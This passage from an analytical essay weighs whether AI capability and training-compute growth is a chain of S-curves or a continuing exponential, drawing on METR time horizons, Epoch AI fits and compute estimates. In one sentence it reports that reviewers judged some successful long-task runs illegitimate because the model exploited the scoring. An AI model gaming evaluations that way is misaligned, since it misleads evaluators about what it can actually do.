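Khatri and colleagues also used a fitted curve to forecast the result of their longest run successfully. They fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the score levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. When they left out the first 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645. Estimating a ceiling from early data usually fails, but the researchers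 had data from half of the run, and by then the curve had probably bent enough to make an estimate possible.

These ceilings were well below 1, the maximum possible score, and moved when the recipe changed, so the scoring limit can't explain them. But each ceiling belongs to a particular model trained repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 problems. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and surpassed the small model's performance using one sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. The experiments show that a component can flatten when everything else stays fixed, a condition that rarely holds at AI companies.

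Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then removed them one at a time. Most removals barely changed the ceiling. The more precise arithmetic, which added 0.09 on its own, made little difference to the small model once the other improvements were in place. Different techniques can fix the same weakness, so a technique's M in the start-rate formula depends on what developers already use. Multiplying separately measured gains can therefore overstate how far a chain will go.

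### Many small steps that add up to a power law

Reinforcement learning produces a few large S-curves with visible ceilings. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict text, looks much smoother. As developers add parameters and data, the model's prediction error, or loss, falls along a power law, which appears as a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* how this line could consist entirely of steps.

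They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in separate chunks, which they call quanta, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. A common rule of grammar would come early and an obscure fact late. If the use of quanta follows a power law, the one ranked k in usefulness is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−α), where α is greater than 1. Assume that every missing quantum costs the model the same amount each time it is needed. After the model has learned the first n, the loss that remains comes from all the others:

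loss ∝ Σ k^(−α) over all k > n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−(α − 1))

With α = 2, each tenfold increase in the number of quanta cuts the remaining loss by a factor of about ten, from about 5.8% of the original after 10 quanta to 0.6% after 100 and 0.06% after 1,000. The model may learn each quantum suddenly, but each accounts for so little of the total loss that no step is visible. This also explains how an ability can appear abruptly while the model's overall loss falls smoothly.

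Rare quanta take longer to learn because the training text contains fewer examples of them. In the version in *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the number of training steps needed to reach quantum n grows as n^α, so loss falls with the number of steps S as S^(−(α − 1)/α). With α = 2, a model trained for a hundred times as many steps learns ten times as many quanta, and its loss falls to a tenth.

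The evidence for the model is suggestive. Michaud and colleagues confirmed its predictions on small artificial datasets. They then automatically sorted the behaviour of real language models into skills and found tentative evidence that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the power law the theory needs. But other mechanisms can also produce power-law scaling. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law by assuming that the sizes of obstacles to learning follow an exponential distribution. *Physics of Skill Learning* also points out that for α = 1 the quantization model predicts no benefit from larger models, which disagrees with observation.

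If the quantization model is right, it supports the claim that S-curves can add up to a smooth trend, but it also removes much of the worry that the trend will stop because nobody has a good idea for the next curve. An AI model learns the next quantum once developers provide enough computation and data, without a researcher having to invent it. The number of quanta learned, n, grows as S^(1/α), where S is the number of training steps, so a developer who multiplies training steps by a constant factor every year gets more new quanta each year than the year before. Such a chain still stops when the money or data runs out.

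### Whether any evidence could refute the view

The main objection to the chain view is that enough S-curves will fit any rising series. Suppose a series has 20 yearly values, each higher than the last. If each of the 19 gaps is given one steep S-curve as tall as that year's rise, the sum of the curves and the first value passes almost exactly through every point, even if the data came from a perfect exponential. A close fit is therefore no evidence that the curves correspond to anything real.

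Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, show how this can happen in practice. They describe the history of AI as a sum of logistic waves:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave has its own height aᵢ, midpoint mᵢ and width wᵢ, so three waves and a starting level need ten adjustable numbers. The main dataset is a running total of well-known AI systems at 60 dates between 1950 and 2023. In the fit, the current wave grows fastest around 2024, and the authors expect it to fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation arrives.

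Jin and colleagues' model fit better than the simpler models they tried. But a logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so a flexible logistic model should nearly always fit at least as well as an exponential one. They rightly used a score that penalizes extra parameters, but such scores normally assume independent errors, and in a running total each year's count carries over into every later year. The data are also counts of notable systems built, which can peak while the systems keep improving.

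A bigger problem is that no outcome would count against the model, because their forecast holds only if no fundamental innovation arrives. If growth fades by 2040, the third wave has ended as predicted. If it doesn't, a fundamental innovation must have arrived, and a fourth wave will fit the new data.

Hanson ran into a milder version of this. His first model, a plain sum of exponentials, needed a fourth term between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. He couldn't connect it to anything in history and concluded that it was only smoothing the transition. Three growth modes were enough once he let them blend gradually, which shows that an extra curve can improve a fit merely by compensating for the wrong formula.

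Defenders of the chain view can answer the objection by observing each component separately instead of inferring it from the total. Evidence for when a technique started and where its ceiling is must come from outside the trend they want to explain. Khatri and colleagues provided such evidence for a ceiling by varying one recipe at a time and checking the forecast against later training. Chip performance, spending and the length of training runs are also recorded separately.

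The chain view makes a testable prediction if its components are listed in advance. Suppose a new technique has arrived every two years, each bringing a tenfold gain, and the gap then lengthens to four years. Growth should fall from 3.2 to 1.8 times a year. After four years, the total should be ten times lower than the old trend implies, a difference visible even in noisy data. If the total stays on the old trend, either the listed techniques weren't driving it or the list left out something important, and adding the missing item afterwards doesn't make the prediction correct.

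The start date of an S-curve is harder to establish than its ceiling. Researchers publish many techniques, and most come to nothing. If an analyst finds a jump in the data and credits whichever technique came out shortly before it, every jump will confirm the view. A fair count would have to include techniques that looked equally promising but led to no visible rise, and date each one from its first use at large scale, whether or not the trend moved.

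## Whether capability data can tell the two views apart

If AI progress is a chain of S-curves, measurements of ability should eventually show the newest curve starting to flatten. Researchers disagree about whether METR's time horizons already show this. The disagreement is hard to settle because an S-curve's ceiling is hard to estimate until the curve is about halfway to it.

### How early a ceiling can be estimated

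A logistic curve's growth rate starts at r and falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling K already reached. A forecaster who knows r and measures the growth rate at level x can therefore solve for the ceiling:

K = x / (1 − growth rate/r)

When the quantity has reached 10% of its ceiling, its growth rate has slowed to 90% of r. If the measurement is accurate to within 10% of r, the measured rate could be anywhere from 80% to 100% of r. Those rates imply anything from a ceiling at 5 times the present level to no ceiling at all. At the inflection point, where the true ceiling is 2 times the present level, the same error gives an estimate between 1.7 and 2.5 times.

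Epidemiologists face this problem too, because total infections in an outbreak often follow a roughly logistic curve. *Rational evaluation of various epidemic models based on the COVID-19 data* (2020) compared several S-curve formulas on Chinese outbreaks. In Shanghai, none of them gave a reliable forecast before the inflection point on 31 January. The logistic curve also predicted too few infections in all nine cases studied. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of the final size stabilized once the data ran slightly past the turning point. The researchers could also narrow down the turning point without relying on case counts, because the mosquitoes that spread Zika become scarce in Brazil from May.

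A curve that closely fits the data so far can still forecast badly. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem found this in *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks* when they added tiny random errors to an exact logistic curve.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied a harder case, in which growth slows but may not stop. They modelled Spain's first COVID-19 wave and fitted the model to active cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown, when growth was already slowing. They estimated a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak and a 74% chance that it would only slow their growth. Cases peaked around 18 April, perhaps partly because Spain imposed stricter measures on 30 March.

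In the epidemic model used by Castro and colleagues, a bend can mark a change from one exponential to a slower one. With the middle values of their estimates, cases double every 1.7 days before the lockdown and eventually every 31 days. The chart bends sharply, but the epidemic keeps growing until it runs out of people to infect. A logistic curve can't represent this slowdown, because once it bends it has to flatten. When Castro and colleagues simulated this epidemic without noise and fitted their model to its growing phase, the range of possible futures was still wide and included a 3% chance of control.

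AI researchers have much less data than epidemiologists. Castro and colleagues had daily counts, whereas AI researchers have one or two dozen record-setting models spread over seven years.

### METR's straight line

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon:

log h = β₀ + β₁ · (release date)

The horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240) between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes. But o3 was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), which hints that growth had sped up since 2024.

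In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with a larger set of tasks. It did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row of the table uses their old estimates in both columns.

| Models released from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
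| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

With either set of tasks, growth is faster the later the starting date. An S-curve nearing its ceiling would produce the opposite pattern.

The exact rates are uncertain, though. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their own trend for 2024 and 2025, which was based on seven frontier models. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The new tasks made the line steeper by lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026, but this changed the trend very little. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the corrected doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158.

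### An S-curve through the same points

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used METR's results for the 15 models it counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). They wrote that METR had fitted an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Their own S-curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, so by that fit growth was already slowing.

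They also proposed a model with two parts, one for the ability of the base model and one for what reasoning adds:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Each part follows its own S-curve over time, and the reasoning part applies only to reasoning models. On this account, bigger models and more data drove growth until their returns flattened, after which reasoning drove it. The fit puts the base curve's inflection point at 21 November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the reasoning curve's at 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues give both dates without margins of error.

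For comparison, they fitted the same two-part model with exponentials and with splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomials) in place of the S-curves. They measured how far each model's horizons were from METR's estimates. The errors make sense only if the horizons are in minutes, so their square roots give a typical error in minutes.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
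| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error, but Ge and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the models. They fitted the single S-curve to minimize the error shown in the table, while METR minimized the error in the logarithm and the two-part models were fitted to success on individual tasks. Every model was also scored on the data used to fit it, and the two-part models have more adjustable numbers than METR's line. Ge and colleagues add that their model leaves out many sources of progress and that nobody has confirmed that base ability and reasoning multiply. They say continued exponential growth remains plausible and that they want to show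 how fragile forecasts of it are.

### Errors in minutes and errors in proportion

Squared error in minutes gives almost all the weight to the newest models. If a curve predicts twice the actual horizon for GPT-2, it is off by 2 seconds. The same doubling for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes on the old tasks, is an error of nearly three hours. After squaring, the second error counts about 27 million times as much as the first, although the two would count equally if horizons were compared on a logarithmic scale.

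The early years therefore have little effect on how well the single S-curve fits. Giving the first GPT-4 a horizon of zero instead of 5.4 minutes would add only about 2 to the mean squared error. Yet the horizon grew more than a hundredfold from GPT-2 to that GPT-4, and that growth is a large part of METR's case for an exponential. Castro and colleagues fitted their epidemic data in logarithms because a linear scale gives too much weight to later dates.

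Logarithms also suit the errors in these measurements. According to a January note on the measure's limitations by METR (2026), the margins of error have typically been a factor of about two in each direction. A fit in minutes treats estimates of 100 minutes and 2 seconds as equally precise, even though only the first could easily be off by 50 minutes.

This objection applies to the single S-curve and the table of errors, but not to the inflection dates of the two-part model. The fit for that model used the chance of success on each task, which depends on the logarithm of the horizon.

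### A plateau built into the assumptions

The paper by Ge and colleagues also contains a theorem about progress that comes from several technologies whose effects multiply. It describes a product of k S-curves with inflection points spaced evenly, a distance α apart, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Under the theorem, f grows exponentially at rate k before time zero, grows more and more slowly as the curves pass their inflection points, and levels off after the last one. From then on, it stays between 25% and 100% of its maximum.

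The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and the growth rate of σ(z) is 1 − σ(z). This is close to 1 before a curve's inflection point and close to 0 after it. So

growth rate of f = Σ [1 − σ(x − iα)] ≈ the number of curves that have not yet reached their inflection point

With three curves spaced 4 apart, the growth rate falls from 2.98 at time 0 to 2.00 at time 6, 1.00 at time 10 and 0.12 at time 14. No new curve replaces one that flattens, because the model has a fixed number of curves, k, and all of them are growing from the start. The plateau therefore follows from choosing a finite k.

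Each term in the sum can only fall, so growth in the theorem's model can never speed up. METR's estimates show faster growth since 2024, so the theorem as it stands can't describe them. In Ge and colleagues' two-part model, growth can speed up for a while because the reasoning factor starts at 1 and rises later. But that model too has a fixed number of curves and must level off after the second.

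The authors acknowledge that their model includes a plateau unless there are major breakthroughs, and that we can judge whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning only from knowledge of the field. The theorem shows what would happen if new curves stopped starting, but it provides no evidence that they will stop.

### What later models did to the fitted ceilings

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so we can estimate the single S-curve's ceiling by doubling its value there. On METR's old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. The curve must therefore pass through about 100 minutes at its inflection point on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

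Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the same month as the newest model in the fit. In January, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the same older tasks. Alexander's essay uses this overshoot against people who predict plateaus. The overshoot isn't conclusive on its own, because the margin of error for Opus 4.5 extends down to 110 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Several things may have inflated that estimate. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that errors in the human times could make the strongest models' horizons about 30% too high, and couldn't rule out a correction of up to 60%. It has human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks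 over eight hours to be illegitimate because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. The newer tasks also give higher horizons for some models, by 55% in GPT-5's case, so an equivalent ceiling on them might be about five hours.

METR's largest correction would put Opus 4.6's horizon at 4.8 hours, roughly at that adjusted ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR estimated at 16 hours or more, would still exceed it at 6.4 hours. The single S-curve has therefore failed about as clearly as such imprecise data can show.

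The two-part model is much harder to test, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. METR's old trend, extended to that date, gives a horizon of between 4 and 6 hours. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were probably well past that level months earlier. That would mean both forecasts were too low, which doesn't help us choose between them.

In June 2026, the two-part model's reasoning curve is at half its ceiling and its base curve is past the halfway point, so each can at most double the horizon from there. The model's maximum horizon is therefore less than four times the June value, or about a day. A reliable measurement of 40 hours, a human working week, would rule out the model in its present form, though its defenders could add a third curve.

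The chart that started the dispute couldn't provide such a measurement, because METR considers its results unreliable above 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that METR's fitting rule also excludes models above that limit from the trend. Nguyen and Fithian note that the series ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, two months before the forecasts diverge. Newsroom America's headline for METR's November 2026 update reports continued gains, but a gain alone can't show which view is right, because an S-curve also keeps rising for some time after its inflection point.

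### Bends that come from the tasks

Even an accurately measured time horizon could speed up or level off while AI progress stayed steady. For AI, 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute tasks, so a steadily improving system would cross that range quickly and seem to speed up. If difficulty rose unusually fast over some range of longer tasks, the same system would seem to plateau. METR's original tasks stop at 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer ones would continue the pattern.

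The flat range probably doesn't explain the faster growth since 2024. It could have, because the best models' horizons grew from about 4 minutes to an hour between early 2023 and early 2025, just as reasoning models were arriving. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the ability of 26 AI systems directly on the scale of task difficulty. After a simple rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), so a speed-up on METR's chart also appears in the ability scores.

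Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs of one system on one task in METR's data are not independent. If they were, about 60% of the sets of runs should have ended in all successes or all failures, but 83% did. Eight attempts at a task therefore provide much less information than eight independent observations, and a fit that treats them as independent will be too confident in its inflection dates.

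Forecasts from METR's newer tasks also depend heavily on the type of curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, compares four curves that fit about equally well. The straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth of the horizon, reaches a horizon of one working month in September 2028. A power law reaches it in January 2028 and a quadratic in November 2027, while the S-curve almost never reaches it.

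Moss concludes that the choice among these depends on a forecaster's prior beliefs. His power-law result does slightly favour one side, because the curve could have bent in either direction and, when fitted to the data, bent towards acceleration. METR's results were therefore compatible with a future ceiling but gave no sign that growth was slowing.

### Eight curves tested on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) improved on the earlier comparisons by scoring each curve on data left out of the fit. Epoch AI fitted the curves to the early part of a series, recorded how well they predicted the rest, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the six months after the fitted data.

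The researchers compared eight curves on four measures of ability: ECI, METR's time horizon (as a logarithm), an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML. One curve was a straight line, another was a line that could change slope at one date, and a third was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The other five all accelerated, ranging from a line with a slight upward bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

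The two separate lines predicted best on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The conclusion held under other ways of preparing the data, such as counting only the main numbered releases from three large developers.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained for such conditions. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The faster growth may therefore be limited to work of that kind. But the WeirdML data includes only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so the analysis could also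 have missed a real change in the growth rate.

According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. When ECI began, Epoch found that 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, these rates are equivalent to a doubling every 130 days for the frontier and every 304 days for non-reasoning models. The frontier figure is almost the same as METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023.

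This is good evidence of a new growth phase. The two lines divide the models by how developers trained them, so the split wasn't chosen to fit the scores. The two-line model was also tested on later results, unlike the curves of Ge and colleagues. The evidence that the change was abrupt is weaker, because several of the accelerating curves predicted those results nearly as well. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computation when models answer questions.

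The chain view also requires old curves to flatten, and the comparison offers little support for that. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so Epoch AI's test could not have favoured an S-curve. Two of them, the line that can change slope and the pair of separate lines, could have shown a drop in the growth rate, but the slope for reasoning models was higher. The 6 points a year for other models isn't clear evidence of flattening either, because those models are still improving and companies may have put less effort into them once reasoning models did better.

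The data also don't show the reasoning curve flattening. On its dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, Epoch AI still describes the ECI frontier as advancing in a straight line, five months after the inflection point that Ge and colleagues predicted for reasoning. But if the rate of progress had halved in early June, the frontier would be only about 3 points below the old line by that update, and a slope calculated from more than two years of data would hardly change.

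METR's measure has the same delay. Suppose the doubling time rose from 131 to 262 days. After six months, the old trend would predict a horizon 1.6 times as long as the actual one, a difference within the usual margin of error for a single model. After a year, the ratio would be 2.6, which would be noticeable if the tasks were long enough to measure the horizon.

Even then, the slowdown might not be a plateau. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. At first, this would look the same as growth nearing a ceiling, just as the bend in Spain's case counts fitted both a peak and slower growth.

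## The phases of growth in training compute

METR's time horizons cover seven years, and their shape depends partly on which tasks METR chose. Training compute has a much longer record, with estimates going back to the 1950s, and it has no test to saturate. Developers seldom publish the figure, so researchers reconstruct it. They either count the operations a model performs on each training example and multiply by the number of examples, or start from the hardware:

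training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) applies both methods to AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning popular in 2012. Counting operations gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Calculating from hardware use, with two chips running for five and a half days at a third of their peak speed, gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷. Most estimates are less certain, and OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size are small in a series that spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, but they matter a lot when a supposed break in the trend depends on a few models.

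### The acceleration around 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected training compute estimates for 123 well-known systems and divided them into three trends.

| Period | Models | Doubling time | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| 2010–2022 | Regular-scale | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| September 2015–2022 | Large-scale | 9.9 months | 2.3× |

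Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as Moore's law. OpenAI found nearly the same rate, a doubling every two years from 1959 to 2012, and saw little sign of the "AI winters", when funding for the field fell sharply. After 2010, the yearly growth factor roughly tripled. Only 19 systems in the sample date from before 2010, but the difference between the two rates is far too large to be due to chance.

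Training compute began growing faster in 2010, without a sudden jump in its level. Starting the second period in 2012 instead barely changes the result. Because this break permanently raised the growth rate, it looks more like one of Hanson's growth modes than a new S-curve in a chain with a steady overall growth rate.

### OpenAI's estimate of 2018

OpenAI reported in May 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth a year. The increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained to play the board game Go, was 300,000-fold, compared with sevenfold at the pace of Moore's law.

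OpenAI's explanation is close to the chain view. From 2012 to 2014 most researchers trained on one to eight chips, because few had the software to use more. From 2014 to 2016 they used 10 to 100, until dividing the data among more chips brought diminishing returns. Larger batches of data, automated searches for better model designs and specialised chips then raised that limit. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough. Two months later, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth this fast would soon become unaffordable.

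The training compute of the largest models did not keep doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. At the same rate of growth, the largest model of May 2020, 31 months later, would have used about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That model, GPT-3, used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 270 times less.

Sevilla and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's rate when they used the same dates. All their systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero (December 2017) gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, and those from AlphaZero to February 2022 gave 4.5 months. A single line through both periods gave 5.7 months, which is slower growth than in either period alone, because the second line starts about 20 times below the end of the first. Several game-playing systems that used enormous compute raised the end of the first line, and more ordinary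 systems followed.

Sevilla and colleagues therefore preferred to separate the large systems from the rest. With this split, training compute for regular-scale models doubled every 4.5 months before AlphaZero and every 4.2 months after it, while the doubling time for large models lengthened from 3.0 to 8.7 months. But they chose the large systems by eye, then set a numerical threshold to match their choice. They said they were not confident in the distinction.

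### How much depends on AlphaGo

The size of the slowdown depends heavily on whether two programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, count as the largest models of 2017. Most of their computation went into simulating the vast numbers of games they learned from. If they are included, growth looks faster before them and slower afterwards. For record-setting systems since 2016, Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about a year with the two programs and about eight months without them.

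Later estimates of the two programs' training compute are much lower. The list behind Epoch AI's trend since 2010 gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, about 200 times less than OpenAI's figure implies. With that value, compute grew 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, or 4.2 times a year, instead of 300,000-fold. OpenAI's headline comparison would then show no unusual growth.

Growth before 2017 was fast even without AlphaGo Zero. The same list gives 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP for GNMT, Google's translation system of September 2016. That is 14,000 times the compute used for AlexNet four years earlier, an average of one doubling every 3.5 months.

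### Four curves for one series

In 2024 Epoch AI tested for trend breaks on a database with more than three times as many estimates since 2010. It compared four curves. Three of them are versions of one formula for training compute C:

log C = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t\*) + d·(1 if t > t\*, otherwise 0)

With c and d both zero, this is a simple exponential. A kinked exponential lets c be nonzero, so the slope can change at date t\*. A discontinuous exponential also lets d be nonzero, so the level can jump. The fourth curve is a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising.

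Epoch AI scored the curves with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters. The table gives each curve's score minus the simple exponential's, so a negative number means the more complicated curve scored better.

| Models | Kinked | Discontinuous | Hyperbolic | Growth after the kink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models, 2010–2024 | +6 | +9 | +3 | No clear kink |
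| Ten largest at release | −38 | −44 | +37 | 3.3× a year |
| Ten largest, without the two AlphaGo programs | −21 | −19 | +39 | 4.2× a year |
| Ten largest language models, 2017–2024 | −15 | −16 | +19 | 5.0× a year |

Across all notable models, the simple exponential scored best, with growth of 4.1 times a year. But when Epoch AI drew 1,000 random resamples of the data, the kinked curve scored best in 42% of them, so Epoch couldn't rule out a break in the trend.

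Among the ten largest models, both kinds of break outperformed the simple exponential in every resample. Epoch AI prefers the version that excludes AlphaGo, in which growth slows to 4.2 times a year at the start of 2018, though the date could be anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019. Using the five or twenty largest models instead made little difference.

The definition of a large model affects the estimated growth rate more. Applying the 2022 threshold to the 2024 data gives average growth of 3.7 times a year since 2010, while using the ten largest models gives 5.3. Even for the ten largest, estimates of growth after the break range from 3.3 to 4.8 times a year, depending on whether the AlphaGo programs are included and whether the trend line is allowed to jump at the break. Over six years, growth at the higher rate would multiply compute by about nine times as much as growth at the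 lower rate.

The break also does little to improve predictions of individual models' training compute. Epoch AI fitted each curve to nine tenths of the data and predicted the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. Without the AlphaGo programs, the average squared error was 0.53 for the simple exponential, 0.51 for the kinked one and 0.54 for the discontinuous one. Individual models are scattered so widely around the trend that a moderate change of slope barely affects the error within the period studied. The change matters more when the trend is extrapolated. After five years, growth of 5.3 times a year gives a forecast three times as high as growth of 4.2 times a year.

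None of the four curves has a ceiling, so the test couldn't have found an S-curve. But later growth shows that the slowdown wasn't the bend of a logistic curve. From 2010 to mid-2020, the training compute of the largest models grew by a factor of 6.9 a year on average. If a fall from that rate to 4.2 had been such a bend, the formula for estimating a ceiling would put compute at about a quarter of its maximum in 2018, so it could only have quadrupled. The largest known training run has grown more than 50,000-fold since 2018.

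### Why growth slowed around 2018

Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early deep learning used far less hardware than researchers could already get. Once researchers saw that bigger models worked better, they could scale up training quickly on small groups of chips. Training runs above about 10²² FLOP needed better hardware and large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

OpenAI's figures show why that threshold is plausible. The large experiments of 2014 to 2016 used at most about 100 chips, each rated at up to 10¹³ operations a second and running at about a third of that speed. At that rate, 100 chips would have needed about a year to perform 10²² operations, so a training run beyond that threshold needed a company to build infrastructure for it.

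On this account, the share of available hardware that went into a single experiment followed an S-curve, since it started tiny and couldn't exceed 100%. While that share was rising, the compute used in an experiment grew faster than the supply of hardware. Once the share stopped rising, compute had to grow more slowly, but it still grew because the supply of hardware did.

The record holders in Epoch AI's list fit this explanation well. The record rose only from 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2016 to 8.7 × 10²¹ three years later, just below the supposed threshold. Within six weeks in autumn 2019, Nvidia, Google and DeepMind published models trained with 2.2 × 10²², 3.3 × 10²² and 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. By May 2020, GPT-3 had raised the record to 36 times its early September 2019 level.

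Sood and colleagues found the same pattern, a wait followed by a step, in older technologies. A line fitted to the ten largest models smooths it into a gentler slope. But each record depends on the estimate for a single model. OpenAI's figure for GNMT, almost identical to the one in the list, includes a guessed factor of about 32 for the extra data in Google's production version. Without GNMT, the record would still have grown by a factor of only 1.5 a year between January 2016 and September 2019. If the old estimate for AlphaGo Zero is right, the record passed 10²² in 2017 and the standstill came later, since GPT-3 used only about 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Either way, the record barely moved for two and a half to three years, but only the newer estimates support a barrier at 10²².

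Sevilla and colleagues had suggested other causes for the slow growth of large models between 2016 and 2022. One was the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when graphics cards sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times the recommended price. It came too late to have caused a slowdown around 2018. Another was the difficulty of splitting a model among many chips, which is part of the obstacle Epoch AI describes. They also suggested tight budgets, but these seem an unlikely cause because GPT-3 set a new record at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. Their last suggestion was large models that companies never disclosed, whose effect is impossible to check.

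### Language models catch up

Language models have their own break two years later. Epoch AI found that training compute for the ten largest grew by an average of about 10 times a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but only 5 times a year after mid-2020, so growth before the break must have been faster than 10 times a year. The break could lie between April 2019 and December 2021, and the later rate could be from 3.1 to 7.3 times a year.

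Each new OpenAI GPT model used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, but the time between models grew, so the growth rate fell.

| Step | Growth in compute | Gap between releases | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 106× | 8 months | 730× |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 163× | 15 months | 53× |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 65× | 34 months | 4.5× |

OpenAI could follow GPT-1 with much larger models so quickly because GPT-1 was small. In June 2018 its training compute was about 1/480 of the record, so OpenAI could multiply it many times over using hardware that other researchers already had. GPT-3 was the largest model in the world, and anything bigger needed a bigger cluster than anyone had used. From then on, language models held the record for training compute, so their compute grew at the same pace as the record.

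Such a catch-up can look like an S-curve. Suppose, for example, that the largest systems of any kind grow fivefold a year, while a new type of model starts at 0.8% of their size and grows 25-fold a year until it reaches them.

| Year | Largest systems | New type | New type's size relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 200 | 4% |
| 2 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 20% |
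| 3 | 125,000 | 125,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 625,000 | 625,000 | 100% |

The last column rises slowly, then quickly, and flattens at 100% because the new type's relative size cannot go higher by definition. Its compute has no ceiling in this example and keeps growing. On a logarithmic chart, the line for its compute only bends from a steeper slope to a gentler one. The bend of 2020 therefore doesn't show that language models were reaching a limit on their growth.

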